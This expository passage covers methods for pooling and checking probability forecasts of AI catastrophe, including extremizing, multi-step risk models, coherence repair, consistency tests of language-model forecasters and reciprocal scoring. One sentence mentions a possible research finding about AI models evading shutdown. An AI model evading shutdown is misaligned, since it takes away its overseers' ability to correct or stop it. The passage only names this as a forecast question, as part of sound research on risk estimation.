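When questions resolve, their outcomes can show which pooling rules work and why. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues treated each rule as if it were a forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, used the BIN model to estimate its bias, information and noise, and compared it with the individuals whose forecasts it combined.

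In one study, simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the questions resolved, the noise reduction from taking the plain mean improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. Averaging also added bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, for a net gain of about 0.05. The bias arose because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Noise can push a 2% forecast up a long way but hardly down at all, so the mean drifts towards 50%.

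Trimming removed almost all of the added bias, but the researchers found no principled way to decide how much to trim when a panel has answered only once. They recommend the probit average, which reduced noise and kept bias and information roughly the same as for individual forecasters. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 brought only a small improvement, in line with the limit on the effective number of forecasters, and did not reduce the mean's pull towards 50%.

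A more ambitious method, the regularized Bayesian aggregator, weights every possible split of the disagreement into noise and private information by how well it fits the forecasts. It improved all three components, and about half of its gain came from lower noise. It did as well as the probit average even with five forecasts, but worse when almost all the forecasters were teammates. People who have already talked disagree mostly because of noise, and the method treated some of that noise as private information. Plain averaging in log-odds or probits is therefore probably better for second estimates, made after the panel has exchanged reasons.

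Prediction markets also improved all three components. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the pooled probability. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so she has an incentive to use what she knows. A market on extinction lacks this incentive, because nobody could collect on a correct "yes".

### Extremizing

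Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. There is a good argument for doing this when analysts have different evidence. Suppose two analysts start at 50%, and each finds evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Both estimate 80%, so any average of their estimates is also 80%. If they found the same evidence, 80% is right, and extremizing would make the estimate overconfident. If they found independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, and the right answer is 94%. The log-odds of 94% are twice those of 80%, so the right factor in this example is 1 if the evidence overlaps completely and 2 if it doesn't overlap at all.

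An organiser can't work out the overlap from the pooled answer, so they have to estimate the factor from questions that have resolved. Satopää and colleagues tested a version of this by averaging the forecasters' probits, multiplying the average by one number and adding another. They chose both numbers to fit all the questions except the one they were predicting. Other refinements, such as giving more weight to people who had been accurate or dropping older forecasts, also need a record of outcomes.

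For AI risk, the factor matters a great deal:

| Factor applied to the log-odds | Panel's pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 2.7% |
| 1.2 | 1.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 0.07% |

The factor used in geopolitical tournaments to push combined forecasts away from 50% would be hard to justify for AI risk. Tournament forecasters followed different news in the weeks before a deadline, while people who estimate AI risk for 2100 have mostly read the same arguments, which suggests a factor close to 1. A noisy and overconfident panel may even need a factor below 1, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

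It is also unclear whether the adjustment should raise or lower the pooled estimate. The regularized Bayesian aggregator moves the estimate away from the forecasters' common prior, the probability they would give from their shared information alone. Satopää and colleagues had no record of the priors, so they used 50%. But the members of a panel might start from the belief that a technology has about a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and then each find separate reasons to worry more about AI. Their evidence has raised the estimate, so combining it should raise the estimate further. With a factor of 1.5, moving the panel's 2.7% away from 50% gives 0.45%, while moving it away from 0.1% gives 12.5%.

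Extremizing also removes the guarantee that the combined forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average. If a catastrophe happens, an extremized forecast of 0.45% has a log score of −5.40, below the members' average of −3.73.

### Pooling inside a multi-step model

The choice of pooling method is harder to notice when an estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much can depend on that choice. It was an entry in a contest on AI forecasts held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. The essay adapts a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and uses a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The survey assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets built, and each question assumed that the earlier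 steps had happened.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Systems with the intended goals are much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
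| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% |

When the survey asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. The essay then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

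The drop from 18.7% to 1.6%, which the essay presents as a discovery about uncertainty, depends partly on how the estimates are averaged. One low estimate does make a product small, and high estimates for the other steps can't offset it because no step can exceed 100%. But the averages in the table are geometric means of odds, taken over the estimates for each step in one calculation and over the products in the other. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products is about 9.7%, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives almost the same figure.

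A smaller example shows why the order matters. Two people answer three questions, one saying 99% every time and the other 10%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 45% |
| Use arithmetic means, before or after multiplying | 16% |
| Multiply random combinations, then pool by the geometric mean of odds | 4.8% |

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to more extreme answers. These are the 99% answers if you combine the estimates for each step, and the tiny products if you multiply the steps first.

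Readers of the essay objected to its use of this rule on the products. If the products are the risks in different worlds we might be living in, as the essay describes them, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time, the chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%, because each case counts in proportion to its probability. By the same reasoning, the essay's own figures contradict its estimate of 1.6%. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, the overall risk is at least 2.5%.

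The defence of the 1.6% is that the products are forecasts from imaginary members of the community, and that the geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to pool forecasts. This would justify the figure but undermine the essay's other main claim, that we probably live in a low-risk world. That claim treats each product as the risk in a possible world, and a spread of opinions doesn't show how likely each world is. The essay's author concedes that people could argue about the choice of average, and cares more about the distribution than about the 1.6%.

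Another objection is that the random combinations treat a person's answers to different steps as unrelated. In the small example, the two real people's own answers give products of 97% and 0.1%. The mean of these is 49%, three times the figure from the random combinations. The essay calls its method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the actual survey, ignoring these correlations mattered less than the choice of average, because pooling each respondent's own product by the geometric mean of odds gives about 2.3%.

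The result is also sensitive to a few low answers. The author replaced answers of 0% with 1% but left other small answers unchanged. Removing the outliers from each step, as a reader suggested, raised the estimate to roughly 7%.

The model's structure may matter more than any of this. The model requires six things to go wrong in a row and considers only one AGI, although the author acknowledges that containing one system wouldn't guarantee containing the next. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns about the limits of "linear" models of AI risk, and argues that someone with no view about the separate layers of such a model should arrive at a higher probability of doom than it first suggests. Someone with no idea who answers 50% to each of six steps gets 1.6% by multiplying them. If the same person gives 50% to each of six independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, the chance of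 at least one is 98%. Every member of a panel answers within the structure that the organiser chose, so no pooling rule can remove the bias it introduces.

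## Checking estimates for consistency and repairing them

An organiser can also check one person's answers to related questions against each other, because the laws of probability restrict which answers can go together. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by then at 1%. Extinction would be such a catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two, and at least one of her numbers is wrong. Probabilities that obey these laws are called coherent, and an organiser can check coherence completely without knowing any outcomes.

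### Checks that suit AI risk

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation add up to 100% | AI catastrophe by 2100: 5%. No AI catastrophe by 2100: 90% |
| Paraphrase | Two descriptions of one event get the same number | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity: 4%. AI leaves at most nine tenths of humanity alive: 7% |
| Horizon | An event is never less likely over a longer period | AI catastrophe by 2050: 3%. By 2100: 2% |
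| Severity | Extinction is never likelier than catastrophe | Extinction: 2%. Catastrophe: 1% |
| Cause | One cause is never likelier than all causes together | Extinction from AI: 3%. Extinction from anything: 2% |
| Partition | Outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility add up to 100% | AI turns out well: 50%. Mixed: 40%. Badly: 25% |
| Either-or | "A or B" is at least as likely as each and no likelier than their sum | Catastrophe from misuse: 2%. From loss of control: 3%. From either: 8% |
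| Conditional chain | The chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A | Advanced AI by 2060: 80%. Catastrophe by 2100 if so: 10%. Catastrophe by 2100: 3% |
| Expected evidence | Today's estimate is the weighted average of the estimates one would give after learning an answer | Catastrophe: 5%. If a treaty passes (50% likely): 2%. If it doesn't: 4% |

The conditional chain is the most useful of these for AI risk, because people often reason about that risk in steps. In the table's example, the first two answers imply a risk of at least 80% × 10% = 8%, and advanced AI that arrives after 2060 could only add to it, but the forecaster's direct answer is 3%. She could raise that answer to 8%, lower the conditional estimate from 10% to 3.75%, or lower the chance of advanced AI by 2060 from 80% to 30%. These changes reflect very different opinions about AI, so she has to go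 back to her reasons to decide which one she holds. She may find that she took the 3% from a published survey and had worked out the 10% herself.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration pass the expected-evidence check. They started from an estimate of 0.1% and gave a 1% chance to the finding about AI models evading shutdown. They expected their estimate to be 1% with the finding and 0.09% without it. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average 0.099%, almost exactly their starting estimate.

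Some checks are easy to pass. A forecaster who gives the same 2% for 2030, 2050 and 2100 satisfies the horizon rule, although her answers imply no additional risk between 2030 and 2100.

Noise alone can cause a failed check, even when the judge's reasoning is sound. Suppose a judge's settled opinion is 2% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. If her answers vary from one occasion to the next as much as those in the invented audit, she will give the longer period the lower number about 35% of the time. The organiser can therefore use failed checks as another measure of occasion noise.

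The organiser should scatter the related questions through a long questionnaire. If they appear side by side, many people will notice the rule and adjust the second answer to fit the first, which removes the contradiction but may leave the error in place.

### The coherence theorem

Finding a contradiction shows that something is wrong. A theorem goes further and shows that a better set of answers exists. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, credit the first version to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who proved it for squared error, and an extension to Dennis Lindley. Their own version covers every continuous proper scoring rule. Take any list of events and add up a forecaster's scores for all of them. Then:

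- If her forecasts are incoherent, some coherent set of forecasts gets a better total whatever happens.
- If her forecasts are coherent, no other set does at least as well whatever happens.

If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of no catastrophe at 90%, the second estimate implies a 10% risk. Averaging 5% and 10% gives repaired estimates of 7.5% and 92.5%.

| | Catastrophe forecast alone | Both forecasts together |
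|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens: before repair | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Nothing happens: after repair | 0.005625 | 0.01125 |
| Catastrophe: before repair | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |
| Catastrophe: after repair | 0.855625 | 1.71125 |

The total Brier score improves by 0.00125 whichever outcome occurs. As with pooling estimates from several people, this gain doesn't require knowing the outcome, but here the pooled estimates come from one person.

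Geometry shows why the repair improves her total Brier score whichever outcome occurs. Her two forecasts can be plotted as the point (0.05, 0.90), with the probability of catastrophe on one axis and of no catastrophe on the other. The possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and her total Brier score is the squared distance from her point to the outcome that occurs. The coherent forecasts are the points on the line between the two outcomes. The repair moves her point to the nearest of them, (0.075, 0.925), and this step meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either outcome therefore falls by the squared length of the step, which is 0.00125.

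With more events, the coherent forecasts form a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are the possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner, so its total squared error falls by at least the squared length of the move, whichever outcome occurs. Predd and colleagues extend the argument to the log score and other proper rules by replacing squared distance with a different measure of distance for each rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves the result under weaker conditions, without requiring the total score to be a sum over separate events.

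The size of the gain can depend on what happens. Changing the forecaster's estimates from 2% for extinction and 1% for catastrophe to 1.5% for both improves her total score by 0.00005 if neither happens or if humanity dies out. If a catastrophe happens but humanity survives, her score improves by 0.01005, about 200 times as much.

### What the repair can spoil

The guarantee applies to the total score over the set of questions, but the organiser usually cares about one of them. In the example, the repair raised the catastrophe forecast from 5% to 7.5%, so that forecast alone scores worse if no catastrophe happens. If her 5% was right and her 90% was a careless answer to an oddly phrased question, the repair made the forecast the organiser cares about less accurate.

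Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use an election to illustrate the same problem. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse, but the total squared error of the pair still falls from 0.04 to 0.025, as the theorem requires.

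The guarantee also doesn't cover every coherent set. Someone who replaced the contradictory 5% and 90% with 30% and 70% would be coherent, but if nothing happened, her total score would be 0.18, more than fourteen times worse than her original 0.0125.

Each scoring rule has its own repair, just as it has its own pool, and the repairs can differ widely when probabilities are small. For the answers of 5% and 90%, the log repair is 7.1%, close to the Brier repair of 7.5%. But suppose a forecaster gives extinction a chance of one in a million, then rounds and gives "no extinction" 99%. The Brier repair is 0.5% and the log repair is 0.01%, a fifty-fold difference, though both are mathematically defensible. An organiser who recommends log scores for existential risk should therefore also repair estimates on the log-odds scale.

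The repaired estimate also depends on which questions the organiser asks. If the organiser asks the forecaster about "no catastrophe" in two different wordings and she says 90% both times, she has implied a risk of 10% twice and 5% once. The Brier repair is then 8.3% instead of 7.5%, although she has revealed nothing new about her beliefs.

The second half of the theorem also limits what we can learn from checking consistency. The panel members who said 0.1% and 40% could both have coherent opinions about every related event. Neither would score better than the other in every possible outcome, so we could not rank them by consistency alone.

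### Ten checks for language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency could substitute for missing outcomes. They asked language models groups of related questions, one at a time, and applied ten checks to the answers: negation, paraphrase, consequence (an event can't be likelier than one it implies), expected evidence, four rules for combining events with "and" and "or", and conditional chains of two and three steps.

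The researchers measured violations by the profit a trader could make from them. For example, a forecaster might sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, priced at her own probabilities. If she says 5% for "catastrophe" and 90% for "no catastrophe", a trader can buy both tickets for 95 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. In the researchers' version, prices move as the trader buys, and the guaranteed profit equals the gain in log score from repairing the probabilities. For 5% and 90%, that profit is 0.0093. Their second measure was how far the answers were from those of an imaginary forecaster who samples possible futures from one consistent model.

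Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit reached 0.01, which is the profit when a forecaster gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. That threshold is too generous for AI risk. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to catastrophe and 99% to no catastrophe, her answers imply risks of 0.1% and 1%, which differ by a factor of ten, but the profit is only 0.005 and she passes.

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, all long since superseded. They answered 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that the researchers generated from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

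| Check, by the trader's profit | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional chain, two steps | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain, three steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the second measure, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than general ability did. But the researchers tested few models and left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, and they acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Several checks had almost no relation to accuracy, and on the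 news questions the models that did best on the negation check tended to be slightly worse forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It passes seven of the ten rules in total. It fails the two conditional chains, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%, and one rule about adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. The conditional chains had the strongest correlations with accuracy, perhaps because a forecaster can't satisfy them without saying something definite about how events depend on each other.

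The researchers then tried to use the checks to improve forecasts. Their program took GPT-4o-mini's answer to a question, collected its answers to related questions, and moved the first answer to the value that left the trader no profit. Repeating this several times made the model much more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

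They also built a set of 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve in 2028, to compare forecasters long before the answers are known. This kind of test suits AI risk better than one based on last month's news. But the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within months, and the correlations varied a lot even between two sets of those questions.

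### What newer models show

Consistency has improved in some settings. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested scored excellently on rules such as never giving bitcoin a better chance of ending 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. These checks compare the outcomes of one event, whose probabilities a model can probably compare side by side. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions generated from news stories, rewarding it for accuracy and for honest probabilities. They report that its long-term predictions became much more consistent, although the training used only events that had already resolved. Nobody can yet say whether the long-term predictions also became more accurate.

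Models still give badly inconsistent answers when they answer related questions separately. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, access to web search and asked it 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. They also asked about related events, such as each question's negation. The model's probabilities for a question and its negation should sum to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points. For larger sets of exclusive outcomes, it was off by about 47. The model was also less accurate on the negations, with a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.152 on the original questions.

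The researchers tried many ways of repairing these forecasts, and the table compares the most instructive ones with the original answers. A minus sign means improvement. The "reconciler" is a smaller language model that the researchers trained to read a group of related forecasts together and revise them.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and partition rules |
|---|---|---|
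| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises its numbers to be consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Reconciler that sees the reasons for each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| The same, with reasons but no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |

Making the estimates perfectly consistent improved them slightly when the repair was the theorem's, which replaces them with the nearest coherent set. It made them worse when GPT-5.1 chose its own consistent numbers. Both results fit the theorem, which guarantees an improvement only for the nearest coherent set, and only in the total that includes the related questions.

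The reconciler's accuracy depended more on the reasons behind the forecasts than on the rules. Removing the reasons eliminated most of its improvement in accuracy, while removing its reward for consistency made no significant difference to accuracy. Averaging ten runs without applying any rules removed much of the inconsistency, which suggests that much of it was noise. The average's Brier score was not significantly different from the reconciler's.

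### Repairing a panel's answers

These results favour asking human panellists to repair their own answers before applying a formula. After the first round, the organiser shows each forecaster her conflicting answers and asks which one she wants to change and why. The forecaster with the 8% and the 3% may say that she forgot about advanced AI when she gave the 3%, or that her 10% referred to any serious accident. These explanations help the other panellists in the discussion that follows. The organiser should still keep the original answers, because a forecaster may simply change whichever number is easier to defend.

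The organiser should make these checks before pooling, because averages can hide contradictions. Suppose one forecaster gives 2% for extinction and 1% for catastrophe, and another gives 1% and 4%. Their averages are 1.5% and 2.5%, which look consistent.

Pooling can also create contradictions that no member had. Imagine two coherent forecasters:

| | Advanced AI by 2060 | Catastrophe if so | Both |
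|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Mean | 50% | 30% | 7% |

The first two means multiply to 15%, more than double the mean in the last column. The organiser can avoid this by averaging the chance of advanced AI and the chance of both events, then dividing the second average by the first to get a conditional estimate of 14%. If a panel's estimates are pooled by the geometric mean of odds, even simple totals may not add up, so the organiser should check the pooled numbers again and repair them if necessary.

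Mathematical repair is still useful for contradictions that remain, and for panels whose members answer different questions. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) explains the standard method, the coherent approximation principle, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2006. This method finds the coherent set of probabilities closest to the experts' answers. Members of an AI risk panel have good reason to skip some questions, since a virologist may have no opinion about chip production. Averaging requires every expert to answer every question coherently, but *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) describes a method that allows both skipped questions and incoherent answers. In tests on real forecasts, it was competitive with other ways of combining them.

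### Giving coherent people more weight

An organiser can also give more weight to people whose estimates are more coherent. This is useful for AI risk because it requires only two or more related answers from each person, whereas weighting by past accuracy requires resolved questions.

The procedure first measures the distance between a forecaster's answers and the nearest coherent set. For answers of 5% and 90%, the distance is √0.00125, or about 0.035. A rule then gives less weight to forecasters with larger distances. For example, the weight can be e^(−βd), where d is the distance and the organiser sets β higher to penalise incoherence more heavily. With β at 10, this forecaster gets a weight of 0.70, compared with 1 for someone perfectly coherent. With β at 100, her weight falls to 0.03.

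*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested weighting on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made before the 2008 US presidential election, and found that repair with weighting was more accurate than repair alone. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, from 2013, reports that repairing and weighting the answers gave an improvement of up to 30% over a simple average in two studies. It also offers a remedy for people who say 50% when they mean "I don't know". Extra questions can expose this habit, because giving 50% to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes adds up to 150%.

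*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) reanalysed the 2013 experiments to find out why weighting works. Fifty-eight students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, for example whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. The researchers repaired every student's answers first, so any further gain came from the weights. In the best case, with simulated groups of 100 and very harsh weighting, the average error fell by 21.4%.

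Weighting by coherence worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Collins and colleagues argue that a student who knows about Armstrong will be coherent without trying, because correct answers always fit together, while a student who is guessing has to remember what she said 60 questions earlier to be coherent. Coherence thus identifies people who know the answer, but it can also pick out people who are certain and wrong, because their answers fit together just as well.

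For the same reason, coherence weighting may do little for questions about 2100. Nobody has the kind of knowledge about a future AI catastrophe that a student has about Armstrong. The most coherent panellists may be those with the best memories, or those who read every answer from a spreadsheet of scenarios, which will keep their answers coherent even if every number in it is badly wrong.

Coherence as a general trait could still help. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, found that superforecasters did as well as or better than other forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of coherence. However, when Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on other topics, the gains were small if the related statements were far apart and close to zero if they were together. Collins and colleagues conclude that organisers have little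 to gain or lose from this version of the method.

Weighting by coherence may do more harm for AI risk, because the usual distance measure favours low estimates. Suppose one forecaster says 1% for extinction and 0.01% for catastrophe, a contradiction by a factor of a hundred. Her distance is only 0.007, which gives her a weight of 0.93 when β is 10. Another says 15% for extinction and 10% for catastrophe, a much milder contradiction, but his distance is 0.035 and his weight is 0.70. Tiny probabilities are always close together in percentage points, so people who give them look coherent even when their estimates badly contradict each other, and the weighted average drifts towards them. An organiser who wants to weight by coherence should measure the distance in log-odds and publish the unweighted estimate as well.

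## Scoring forecasters against one another

A forecaster can give coherent answers without doing any research, and under a flat fee she earns as much for a two-minute guess as for a week's work. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, treats this as an economic problem. Research takes effort and nobody can check the result, so a forecaster who cares only about money will do none. The organiser also can't tell which forecasters are good, because nobody has an accuracy record until some of their questions resolve. Himmelstein (2021) calls this the cold start problem.

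A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only a small chance that the organiser will ever check the answer, so a prize a hundred times larger can make up for a 1% chance of checking. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody could collect the prize afterwards. Some researchers have therefore tried to score forecasters against each other.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, pays forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts:

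1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that have no contact.
2. Each group researches the question and discusses it internally.
3. Each member submits a forecast, knowing that her pay depends on how close it is to the other group's median.
4. The organiser calculates both medians and pays each member a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and the other group's median.

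Let M be the other group's median and x her forecast. She can expect a squared distance of

(x − E[M])² + Var(M),

where E[M] is the median she expects. She can't affect the last term, so she earns most by reporting E[M]. That is also her honest estimate of the risk if she expects the other group to be right on average. The method therefore depends on what forecasters think of each other.

### The lazy answer is an equilibrium too

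Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each predict how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise.

If all three say 500 million, nobody gains by changing her answer, so this is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium if all three say 100 million, or if all three say 0. The organiser can't tell which equilibrium the players have reached, because she doesn't know that 500 million is the careful answer.

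Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the careful work, and that Bob and Charlie know that at least one player does. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the careful work themselves.

One diligent player is enough in this game because the prize requires all three answers to match, but one is not enough under the payment rule for real tournaments. If Anna is the only diligent member of a group of 25 and the rest say 0, the group's median is 0, so members of the other group earn the most by also saying 0. More than half of each group has to be diligent, and each group has to expect this of the other.

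The assumption that careful work leads to one answer is harder to defend for AI risk. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after months of work, so a participant trying to give the careful answer would have had to guess which group's answer to match.

### An experiment with checkable answers

Karger and colleagues tested the payment on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. Participants gave five percentiles for each forecast, from the 5th to the 95th.

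The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the Brier condition, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal condition, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control condition, five people would win $100 each in a random draw. The researchers also recruited 17 superforecasters and scored their forecasts against the outcomes.

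The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate, and the secondary measure used all five percentiles. The researchers scaled both so that the control group's average was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. Lower scores are better. Every median in the table is negative because a few very inaccurate people raise the averages.

| Condition | People | Median error, main measure | Median error, secondary measure | Median time spent |
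|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring beat no scoring (p = 0.001) and did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40). On the secondary measure, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). Even on the main measure, standard errors of about 0.05 per group mean that reciprocal scoring could be worse than Brier scoring by roughly 0.15, which is most of the 0.19 that Brier scoring gained over no scoring.

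Participants in the reciprocal condition weren't especially good at predicting the superforecasters' forecasts. For new COVID-19 cases in India, their median was about 122,000, while the superforecasters' was about 75,000. The control group's median of 117,000 was closer to the superforecasters'. The prize probably improved accuracy by making people try harder, which is consistent with the extra time they spent.

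Lehmann objects that the experiment didn't test the method's central idea, because the two groups never predicted each other. The superforecasters were trying to match reality, so the lazy equilibria in the game couldn't arise. The experiment shows that people work harder when they have to match a panel they believe to be accurate, but not what happens when two panels have only each other to match, as they would when forecasting human extinction from AI.

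### The COVID-19 policy exercise

Karger and colleagues had two groups predict each other's forecasts in their study of 13 US policies. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden change in policy, then if the government imposed each policy immediately, whatever the state of the epidemic.

The forecasters expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, at more than 40,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest that year. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

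Nobody can observe how many lives the policies would have saved, so Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking of them with later research. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that bans on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 second from last. Other studies found little evidence that contact tracing worked, and the forecasters had ranked it near the bottom. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

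The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* questions how much such a match would prove. Its author had looked for the best published paper on COVID-19 policies, and points out that forecasters could have done the same and copied the paper's results. Two teams that copied the same paper would also agree with each other.

Only the exercise's forecasts of total deaths can be checked. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but the real figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The ranking could still be right, but these forecasters, chosen for their accuracy, were much too optimistic about the epidemic as a whole.

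After the exercise, 19 participants filled in an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15%.

### What the payment encourages

Suppose a panel member thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, but expects the other group to underestimate it and say 1%. She earns the most by saying 1%. If everyone expects the same bias, they will all reproduce it, including those who know better. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting only people with strong forecasting records, so that nobody has reason to expect a bias. For this to work on AI risk, forecasters would have to believe that skill on short-run questions carries over to forecasts for 2100.

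The payment also discourages people from using evidence that the other group lacks. Lehmann describes an online game that pays two strangers for labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for typing "lynx". Similarly, an engineer who has seen unpublished safety tests has a reason to leave them out of her estimate if she expects the other group not to know about them.

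Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of a team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team is therefore likely to find something like an obscure article. But each person's chance of finding confidential test results might be 0.1%, and then the whole team would miss them about 95% of the time. Even someone who finds the evidence has to persuade about half her team before the median forecast moves much.

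Another problem arises if everyone knows the same published estimate. Suppose it is 1%, and a member finds evidence that on its own would suggest 10%. She trusts both equally, so her honest estimate is halfway between them in log-odds, about 3%. But she expects members of the other group to average the published 1% with their own evidence, which she expects to suggest about 3%, so she predicts their median will be about 1.8%. If they also try to match the other group's median, they will move even closer to 1%, and so should she. If everyone continues this reasoning, they all end up reporting the published figure.

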